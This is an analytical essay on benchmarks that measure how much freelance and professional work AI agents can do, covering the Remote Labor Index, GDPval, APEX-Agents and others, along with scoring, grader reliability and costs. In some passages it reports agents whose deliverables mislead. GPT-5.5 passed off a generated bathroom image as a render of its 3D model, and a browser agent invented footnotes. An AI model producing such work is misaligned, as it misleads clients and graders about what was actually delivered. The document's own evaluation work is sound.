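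Much of the variation in these estimates arises because the studies used different tasks and counted different things. Among the workers that Sehgal and colleagues observed, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The heaviest 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Xu and Malkin's figure of 84% comes from 49 people, and they could not confirm who had used AI. About 41% of those people also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Still, Mechanical Turk looked much worse than Prolific in the same survey, and researchers who used Mechanical Turk workers as a human baseline in 2025 took a serious risk.

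Careless people also weaken the baseline. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes studies from 2018 to 2023 that traced poor Mechanical Turk data mainly to people. Carelessness and AI use can overlap. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the people flagged for AI use passed a simple reading question, compared with 91% of the rest, although the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Some people may have pasted AI text into the open questions and clicked through the others without reading them. A model that outperforms such workers is better than the service clients were buying, which matters for a market test, but it may not be better than a person who was trying.

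The researchers who posted the tasks approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found and 99.7% of the unassisted ones. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. Because they approved almost everything, their approval is very weak evidence of quality.

### Where the microtask test stands

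Nobody can run the test on Mechanical Turk any more. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, Amazon stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, two months before it closed the platform. Amazon's data-labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, can no longer send jobs to Mechanical Turk workers either, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser quoted by The Next Web, said that Mechanical Turk had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it and workers moved to competitors. Its closure is therefore not proof that AI had taken over the work. Some insurance and travel companies were still using the platform and had 35 days to find a replacement. The Next Web also reports that the market for human-labelled data has grown, with newer firms selling expert work, whereas Mechanical Turk sold labels for a few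 cents.

AI already matches crowd workers at routine text labelling. In a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues, models were more accurate than crowd workers on most tasks, at a small fraction of the price, and newer studies still find models closer to expert coders than crowd workers are. This doesn't hold for every microtask. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, lists surveys, data collection, content moderation and government work among its tasks. An AI can fill in a survey, but its answers are no use to a client who wants to know what people think. In Xu and Malkin's study, 30% of the human-written answers asked drone operators to delete personal data, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers.

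None of these experiments had an agent choose its own tasks from the live list, submit them under its own name and keep the earnings.

An AI's success at microtasks is weak evidence that it can complete freelance projects. Gilardi and colleagues had already chosen the texts, defined the categories and split the job into individual labeling tasks, and a freelancer would have to do much of that work alone.

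Mistakes also matter more in longer work. If a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 tweets, the client still has 950 good labels and can have several models vote on the doubtful ones. But one wrong measurement in a building plan can spoil every drawing that depends on it. Suppose a project takes a thousand steps, each about the size of a microtask, and an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never notices them, it has only a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A good agent would catch and fix some of its errors, but a test made of separate 41-second tasks can't measure that ability.

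## Freelance projects as a benchmark: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance jobs, such as making a video, floor plan or game, instead of 41-second tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, published the index in October 2025. Scale AI chose freelance work partly because each job already has a brief, a price and a deliverable, so evaluators can compare the agent's files with a professional's finished work.

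### Collecting the projects

Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 job categories and removed those that would not work as a fixed test. One freelancer had to be able to finish a typical project alone, on a computer and without talking to the client. Evaluators had to be able to open the result in a web browser and judge it immediately. These rules excluded coaching, customer service, project management, photography, mobile apps and search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. They also removed most legal work because the files contained personal information.

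The researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have shown little about the differences between models. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it excludes some of the freelance work that AI does best.

For each remaining category (43 in the body of the paper, 45 in its appendix), the researchers advertised a job on Upwork and hired freelancers to supply samples of their past work. The 358 people they recruited had, on average, completed 89 earlier jobs and worked 2,341 hours on the platform. They supplied 550 projects and received between $15 and $200 for each one, with an average of $41.

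Fewer than half of the projects passed the checks. The researchers asked for missing files, blurred clients' faces, replaced real company names and logos with invented ones, and rewrote each brief under the same three headings: the work, the material provided and the deliverables. They dropped projects if the brief left out something the agent would need or the files wouldn't open in their viewer. They also checked that the freelancer's own work completed the job.

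The researchers got 207 of the projects from freelancers they hired through the advertisements. To cover rarer kinds of work, they added 33 projects they found online, with the creators' permission, and seven more they bought or commissioned. These add up to 247, though the final set has 240. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio production, game development and data analysis. The researchers published ten projects as examples and kept the other 230 private so that developers could not train their models on them.

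### How closely the set resembles Upwork

The longest project took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work and $143,991. Some freelancers reported what the client had paid, and others estimated a fair price for doing the work again. Brand and Burnham find it somewhat reassuring that the hours and prices rise together.

The prices may still be somewhat high. The mean project paid $633 for 28.9 hours of work, or about $22 an hour. But the freelancers' total Upwork earnings averaged $23,364 each, which comes to about $10 for every hour they had worked there. They may have sold the researchers their better-paid projects, or remembered the prices as higher than they were. However, the prices were often several years old and the researchers did not adjust them for inflation, which makes them lower than they would be in today's dollars.

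The index's average project time matches that of the sampled Upwork jobs, but its mix of work differs from what clients post. Mazeika and colleagues compared the mix with Upwork's list of categories, in which a rare kind of job counts as much as a common one, and they acknowledge that posted jobs lean more towards software. Brand and Burnham attribute the index's lean towards multimedia to the rule that evaluators must be able to see or hear the result.

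The mix of projects can change a score a great deal. An agent that succeeds at 60% of software projects and 20% of everything else would score 28% on a set that was one-fifth software and 40% on a set that was half software. An automation rate on the index is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all Upwork jobs an agent could do.

### How evaluators judge a deliverable

An evaluator reads the brief, opens the client's files and studies the freelancer's work before examining the agent's. The evaluator then judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the commissioned work. The agent's files get a 1 if they satisfy the brief less well than the freelancer's, or if their quality is so much worse that the client would refuse them. They get a 2 if they satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's and the client would accept them, and a 3 if they are also better overall.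 Three evaluators grade each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They trained evaluators to allow the agent the same small flaws as the freelancer, and to stop as soon as they found one that made the work unusable. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average. They were not blind to which work was the AI's, since their training covered the common faults of AI deliverables, which could have made them stricter with it.

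The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but evaluators who reject nearly everything will agree on most projects whatever their reasons. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree on about 94% of them (0.97² + 0.03²).

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that the evaluators had passed, to remove mistaken successes. Two of them also graded a random sample of 50 projects themselves and found no mistaken failures. A sample that small can't rule out rare mistakes, and the researchers put the upper limit at 5.8% with 95% confidence. If evaluators had wrongly failed 5.8% of the work, a true success rate of about 8% would have appeared as 2.5%.

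Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement among evaluators to fall as the agents' work improved, because faults would be harder to spot. Evaluators would then need more time or expertise. An agent that scores around 40% presumably produces much more work that is hard to judge than the agents tested at launch did, so we should not assume that the 94.4% agreement rate applies to recent results.

### Counting money instead of projects

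The researchers also measure success by value. They add up the freelancers' prices for the projects that an agent completed and call the total "dollars earned". The best agent at launch completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. The projects it completed averaged about $290, less than half the mean price of all the projects.

"Autoflation" measures how far AI lowers the cost of buying all 240 projects. For each project, the researchers take whichever is cheaper: the freelancer's price, or the cost of the cheapest AI deliverable that evaluators accepted. If no agent succeeded, the freelancer's price stands. With *H* for the freelancer's price and *A* for the cheapest successful AI,

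autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

If three projects are priced at $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can do only the first, for $10, the cost of all three falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* defines a similar measure, "cost savings", as the average of the percentage savings on each project. In this example it would be 30%, the average of 90%, 0% and 0%, because each project counts equally whatever its price.

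Both measures leave out the money spent on failed attempts. Autoflation also uses the cheapest success from any of the agents tested, as though the client knew beforehand which one to use. Autoflation is therefore an upper limit on what clients could save.

The researchers also compare agents directly by asking evaluators which of two AI deliverables is closer to one that a client would accept. They convert the answers into scores using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The freelancers' work is fixed at 1,000, and the best agent at launch scored about 510. The scores could distinguish between agents even when nearly all of them failed, but two evaluators gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

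### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The researchers tested six agents at launch. Manus, a commercial agent, completed the most projects, six (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. By February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had completed ten (4.17%) using Claude Cowork, the company's scaffold for office work. That was only four more than Manus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The next results, from July 2026, were clearer. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all beat every earlier agent. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for the model and includes scores for three other recent models.

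| Results published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (Claude Cowork) | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
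| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which suggests that the scores include the ten public projects, although Mazeika and colleagues describe using only the 230 private ones. Even if a later model had seen all ten in training, that would have added about four percentage points to its score at most.

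Many reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, including Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had results for only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score means Fable 5 completed 35 projects, and it would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22 missing ones. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. Anthropic later restored access, and the revised score of 15.8% implies that Fable 5 completed three of the remaining 22.

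Human evaluators graded the results published in October and July, and Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, manages the grading. Anthropic published the November scores itself and describes the method in a longer technical document, not on its product page. According to the product page, Fable 5.2 ran at "high effort", a setting for how much work the model does. Anthropic used a higher setting on another benchmark in the same table, so 41.3% may not be the model's highest possible score.

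If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for Fable 5's score and about six for Fable 5.2's. The rise between them is far too large to be chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but singled out this result as proof that it could do previously impossible tasks.

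### What changed besides the model

The agents tested in July had a much better setup than those tested at launch. In that first round, some agents worked through typed commands and others on a Linux desktop, where a session lasted an hour by default. Brand and Burnham point out that little of the relevant software was installed. Agents could spend up to $30 per project but spent an average of only $2.34. Even then, the choice of scaffold affected results. GPT-5 completed four projects using typed commands and two using the desktop.

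The researchers extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Opus 4.5, which still scored only 3.75%. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety switched to Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, the scaffolds that programmers use every day. It also added a tool that let the agent take a screenshot, click or type, and look again, so that it could operate programs made for people. More than 30 of these programs were available, including Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. The agent had up to 24 hours for each project and could use a powerful graphics processor.

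Agents tended to overrate their own work, so the team also had a separate critic agent open the finished files and check them against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker agent then revised the files until the critic approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which needed more to finish most projects because its prices were higher.

The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but gave no figure for the improvement. Part of the rise from 4.17% to 8.33% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 could therefore come from the new arrangements. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the same scaffold and a critic, so these can't explain why Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5's larger budget might have helped.

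The test set-up is a less likely explanation for Fable 5.2's jump to 41.3%. In the same table, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, close to the 15.8% that the July evaluators gave Fable 5. If Anthropic had tested its models under much easier conditions, Fable 5.1 should have beaten Fable 5 by more. Unless Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 differently, most of the improvement came from the model.

### How the agents failed

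Most of the failures at launch were easy to see, such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults described in about 400 evaluations, where a deliverable could have more than one. Poor quality affected 46% of the deliverables and missing parts affected 36%. Another 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% had files that contradicted each other, as when a house changed its appearance from one view to the next.

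Most of the few successes were jobs that an agent could do by writing code or generating images or sound. Manus made two Halloween advertisements for a food company, and Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive chart for a web page. Other agents made sound effects for a retro video game and separated a singer's voice from the music.

By July the failures had become harder to spot. In one project, a client had an engagement ring with a rectangular stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut, a long oval with pointed ends. The client asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier AI models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and a jeweller would not have accepted them.

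Another client wanted to redesign an apartment and supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The client asked for an accurate plan, several furniture layouts, and 3D models of three bathroom designs, with realistic pictures (renders) made from those models. The original freelancer reported spending 22 hours on it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid and discovered later that the model was useless for planning the room.

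Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and the most detailed model of the three agents, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would still have refused them. It judged the same of Fable 5's 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, although the movement was smoother than in earlier attempts and matched the voiceover better. The time a project had taken the freelancer did little to predict whether an agent would fail. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

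### An automated judge that was too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive. At 11.4 minutes per evaluation and three evaluators per project, grading one agent takes about 137 hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore tested whether an AI agent could do the grading. This automated judge opened the freelancer's files and those of the agent being graded in the appropriate programs, inspected both, and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work.

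The team adjusted the judge's acceptance threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of four earlier agents' work overall, as the human evaluators had. They then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

| Agent | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. It still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect). An automated judge could therefore help a developer decide which of two versions of an agent is better, but the percentage of projects it accepts can't be used as an automation rate.

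The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's limited skill with professional software. To catch GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, the judge needed to open the 3D file and examine the shapes. An agent that struggles to use such software to make a 3D model will also struggle to inspect one.

The new critic may have made matters worse. Worker agents in the July round revised their files until another AI approved them, which would tend to remove the faults that an AI can detect and leave the ones it can't. An automated judge that misses the same faults as the critic would then find few faults in the files. The team also set the threshold so that the judge accepted the right number of projects from the earlier agents, but not necessarily the right ones, and a threshold that works on obviously bad files may not work on polished ones.

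Agents have improved at operating computers since July, so a judge built on a newer model might do better. Researchers would still have to check its judgments against people's for each new generation of agents, because this judge looked accurate until it graded models it had not been adjusted for.

### What an accepted project costs

With its $150 limit and a success rate of 15.8%, Fable 5 would cost up to $949 for each accepted project ($150 divided by 0.158), about 50% more than the mean project price of $633. The same calculation gives maximums of $800 for GPT-5.5 and $600 for Opus 4.8, which both had $50 limits. The real costs were lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that agents would seldom reach them, but it did not publish the average costs.

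The $949 is an average over many different projects, and a client with a single project can't expect to get it done by paying for about six attempts. An agent that can't transcribe music will probably fail again on the next try. A realistic client would try the agent once and hire a freelancer if it failed. If the attempt costs *C*, the freelancer charges *P* and the agent succeeds with probability *s*, the client pays

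*C* + (1 − *s*) × *P*

on average. Trying the agent first saves money only if *C* is less than *s* × *P*. For a $633 project, an attempt by Fable 5 would have to cost less than $100. At the full $150, the client would pay $683 on average, or $50 more than by going straight to the freelancer.

Fable 5.2 changes the result. Anthropic lists its price as 20% lower than Fable 5.1's, but doesn't report how much each attempt at a project in the index cost. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 limit as Fable 5, an accepted project would cost at most $363, counting failed attempts. A client who tried it first on a $633 project, and hired a freelancer if it failed, would pay $522 on average and save $111. But half of the projects cost $200 or less, and even on a $200 project an attempt would have to cost less than $83 to save money. Attempts at small jobs probably cost less, but the published figures don't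 show how much less.

These calculations assume that an agent is as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones, which was not true of the best agent at launch. They also leave out the client's time. At 11.4 minutes per check, a client would have spent 7.6 hours checking Manus's work for each acceptable deliverable, compared with 72 minutes for Fable 5 and 28 minutes for Fable 5.2. Real clients would need longer than the evaluators, who could compare the agent's work with a freelancer's finished version.

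### What score would match a person

A score of 100% would mean that an agent had equalled or beaten the original freelancer on every project. Even an equally good second freelancer would score lower, because some of their work would turn out worse. Human level must therefore be below 100%, but the index doesn't include a second set of professional work that would show how far below.

A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose two equally skilled professionals do every project, and evaluators call a fraction *t* of the results equally good. Each professional does better on half of the rest. Since ties count as successes, the second would score

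*t* + (1 − *t*) / 2 = (1 + *t*) / 2

With no ties, this is 50%. If evaluators found 60% of pairs equally good, it would be 80%. Ties are probably common under the index's rules, because evaluators overlook small flaws and mainly judge whether a client would accept the work. Human level would then be well above 50%, compared with Fable 5.2's 41.3%.

However, the original freelancers had some advantages. They could usually question the client and revise their work after feedback, while the agents could not. The freelancers also chose which past projects to sell, and the researchers kept only those where the work had succeeded. An average professional working only from the written brief might lose to these selected examples more often than assumed in the model. Most specialists could then score below the 80% threshold that some forecasters use.

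The Remote Labor Index also compares AI with a different specialist on each project. Few people could produce a jewellery model, a piece of music, a floor plan and a browser game to professional standards. Fable 5.2 probably already scores higher on the whole set than any one freelancer would, though it still scores lower than a team with an expert for every project.

Researchers could measure human level directly by hiring new freelancers to do a random sample of the projects. The freelancers would work from the same briefs without asking questions, and the same evaluators would grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them. Sixty projects would cost about $38,000 at the mean price. If the new freelancers scored 80%, the margin of error would be about ten points, small enough to tell whether an agent at 41% is close to human level or only halfway there.

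## Other benchmarks of paid work

The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards videos, 3D models and designs. Four other benchmarks test different kinds of paid work, or grade it differently. SWE-Lancer and UpBench use jobs from Upwork, while GDPval and APEX-Agents use tasks that professionals wrote from their own experience. The same AI model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, so forecasters need to know what each score measures.

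### Jobs taken from Upwork

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in early 2025. It contains more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, together worth over $1 million. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent benchmarks, describes two types of task. In one, the model writes code for jobs ranging from small bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. Tests that run the finished software check whether the code works, and experienced engineers verified those tests three times. In the other, the model acts as a manager choosing between proposals for a job, and it passes if it picks the same proposal as the original manager.

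The main score is the total price of the tasks a model passes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones, for a total of $403,000. This is more than a programmer could have earned from the same results, because it includes the price of jobs for which the model only picked a proposal.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 322 completed jobs in eight categories, including engineering, accounting, marketing and translation. Yi and colleagues, who work for Upwork, deliberately chose simple, clearly described jobs with a fixed price and a single milestone. Experienced freelancers turned each client's post into a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria, such as a required word count, a required file type or a mistake to avoid. A freelancer then graded the agent's work, which passed only if it met every criterion marked "critical"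 or "important".

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs at the first attempt, about twice as many as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yi and colleagues then gave the agents the graders' comments on many of the failed jobs and let them try again, which raised Sonnet 4's total to 51.2%. Each model succeeded on roughly a fifth of the jobs it retried. The researchers didn't test a second attempt without comments, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt alone.

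Work that passes UpBench might not satisfy a client. Graders had to be able to check each criterion within a minute or two, and the instructions ruled out subjective words such as "professional", so a dull but complete advertisement could pass. In the procedure Yi and colleagues describe, the agent also receives the rubric with the job, whereas a freelancer has to work out what the client will check.

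The agents also had no web access, though they could read text attachments and save files. Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the software jobs but only 21% of the administrative ones, many of which involved data entry or transcription. A lack of tools probably explains part of that gap.

### Tasks written by professionals

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover much more of the economy. It includes 44 mainly digital occupations with high total pay, such as lawyers, nurses, editors and property managers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each. A typical task is to produce a report, spreadsheet or presentation, and the average task takes a person about seven hours.

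Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's, with neither labeled. Each comparison took them over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work occasionally included the name Grok. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score when the benchmark launched, 47.6% on the 220 tasks OpenAI had published.

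Scores rose quickly. Brand and Burnham reported a February 2026 record of 74%, set by GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.4 later reached 83%. Some of the tasks may also have become easier, because about 5% of all the tasks assume a date that has since passed. For example, one task is to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

OpenAI has since switched to other tests, and the result tables in its *GPT-6 Astra* include neither GDPval nor SWE-Lancer. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. An AI judge compares the work of different models, so the scores don't show how a model compares with a professional. Vellum, a software company, lists 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,824 for Opus 5 on the second version of GDPval-AA. If the points work like chess ratings, as they did in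 the first version, Fable 5.1 would win about 54% of its comparisons with Opus 5.

The APEX-Agents benchmark comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data and tests for AI developers. It covers three well-paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of professionals spent five to ten days on each of 33 invented projects. They took roles such as partner or associate, sent each other emails and produced real spreadsheets and slides. Each project ended with an average of 166 files.

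The professionals wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do with those files. One short task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a separate set of accounts. About 88% of the tasks ask only for a written message, and the rest ask for a new or edited file. An AI judge checks each answer against a rubric with an average of four criteria, and the answer must meet all of them.

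When APEX-Agents launched, Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 24.0%. By June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* then put Opus 5 in first place with a lower score, 43.5%. A change in the test could explain the drop. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that in July Mercor revised the software the agents use, that the leaderboard uses the latest version, and that results from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

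| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Sample | Grader | Unit of score | Best at launch | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Upwork software jobs | Over 1,400 | Software tests, or the original manager's choice | Dollar value of tasks passed | $403,000 of about $1 million | None known for 2026 models |
| UpBench | Simple Upwork jobs | 322 | Freelancers with a rubric | Jobs that meet every required criterion | 39.8%, or 51.2% with feedback | None known for 2026 models |
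| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 1,320, of which 220 are public | Professionals comparing unlabelled work | Work as good as a professional's or better | 47.6% | 83% (GPT-5.4) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 480 | AI judge with a rubric | Tasks that meet every criterion | 24.0% | 49.6% in June 2026, then 43.5% for a later leader |

### One model, four different scores

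GPT-5 was run on most of these benchmarks in 2025. It completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, 18.3% of the tasks in APEX-Agents and 19.6% of the jobs in UpBench, and had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval. Its tools and settings varied, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

A model's score depends heavily on the type of file involved. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index produce visual or audio work, while GDPval consists mainly of research and writing. Even within GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. Claude led overall, and its lead would have been wider with more slides, but GPT-5 would have come first if every task had used plain text. In APEX-Agents, the three best models scored between five and seven percentage points lower when they had to produce or edit a file.

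Longer jobs are usually harder for AI. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But GPT-5 scored lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, and length can't explain that difference, because the average APEX-Agents task takes less than two hours.

The professionals who created the APEX-Agents tasks made them difficult on purpose. They watched leading models, including GPT-5, attempt draft tasks, then revised the tasks in response. Low scores at launch were partly a result of this process, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far it had made the tasks unlike ordinary work. A model also gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria in an average task but completed only 24.0% of the tasks.

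Agents were inconsistent too. Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times, and GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of the tasks but all eight times on only 11.0%. The higher figure matters to a client who can recognise the good attempt, and the lower one to a client who wants to hand over a job without checking it.

Performance also depends on how much detail the request gives. GDPval's graders considered 89% of its requests well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. APEX-Agents tests part of this skill by hiding the relevant files among many irrelevant ones. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes the two benchmarks as complementary, with GDPval testing the quality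 of finished work across many occupations and APEX-Agents testing sustained work across many files and programs under strict criteria.

### Better than a professional, or good enough for a client

An agent can lose to a professional and still produce work that a client would pay for. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker than the professional's.

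These ratings allow a rough estimate of how GPT-5 would have scored if the question had been whether the work was usable. It won 39% of the comparisons and lost 61%, and about 71% of the losing work was usable or better:

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 ≈ 0.82

The same work could score 39% or about 82%, depending on the question asked. The 82% estimate assumes that the re-examined losses were typical and that all the winning work was usable. It also doesn't account for how much harm the worst errors do. The experts rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. A client might stop using an agent after one such mistake.

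Work in the Remote Labor Index has to match the professional's and be acceptable to a client, which is another reason its scores are lower than GDPval's.

### How far to trust the graders

AI judges are much more reliable when they check specific facts than when they judge overall quality. Vidgen and colleagues' AI judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria, but in the Remote Labor Index an automated judge accepted more than twice as many of the newer models' projects as people did. Checking whether an answer contains the right ratio is easier than deciding whether a jeweller would accept a 3D model of a ring.

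The APEX-Agents judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an agent had met, and such small errors can add up. If those errors were independent, a correct answer with four criteria would have a 7% chance of failing (1 − 0.981⁴). The real effect is probably smaller, because the judge made no mistakes when it graded the experts' own answers to all 480 tasks.

In GDPval, two professionals judging the quality of work reached the same verdict 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with a human one 66% of the time. By that measure the automated grader looks nearly as good as a person, but it could still be biased towards a particular model or style. OpenAI continued to recommend human graders.

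Another problem is that developers could train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. Anyone can download all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their rubrics and model answers, as well as the 220 GDPval tasks OpenAI used for its published scores. The Remote Labor Index is less exposed because most of its projects are private.

### Epoch AI's case against reading too much into the scores

Epoch AI published two criticisms of these benchmarks in February 2026. In the first, Brand and Burnham argued that the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply full automation. GDPval provides only the relevant files, whereas an employee has to find them, know which company policies apply and notice when the request conflicts with what another department is doing. APEX-Agents adds clutter, but its files still contain everything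 the agent needs.

People would also still have to check the work, which can take up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average and that reviewing an AI's version took 109. GPT-5 did the work about 90 times faster than a person. But if a professional reviewed each result and redid the task whenever GPT-5 lost, the process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With GPT-5.4's 83% score and the same running and review times, it would be about 2.2 times faster. Even a model that never lost would make it only about 3.6 times faster, unless people checked less or checked faster.

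The second criticism is that benchmarks poorly predict when AI will take over a job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho pointed out that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval while AI's effects on the economy remained small. Ho attributed this gap to researchers' need for tests they can run quickly and often, which favours tidy tasks with clear answers.

Ho gave AI agents three real tasks from work at Epoch. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but the model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho would rather have rewritten it. The third task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

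Ho gave each task a 5% or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026, with the chance reaching 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. Ho didn't expect to lose the job by then, because an employee whose tasks become automated moves on to other tasks. For example, if AI writes better questions for a podcast, the person who used to write them can focus on good follow-up questions during the interview. A forecaster who equates the job with writing questions will predict its automation too early.

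Epoch has since expanded the experiment, giving six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the rubric on average, which is not the share of tasks they finished (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including those two, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

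### What the benchmarks can still predict

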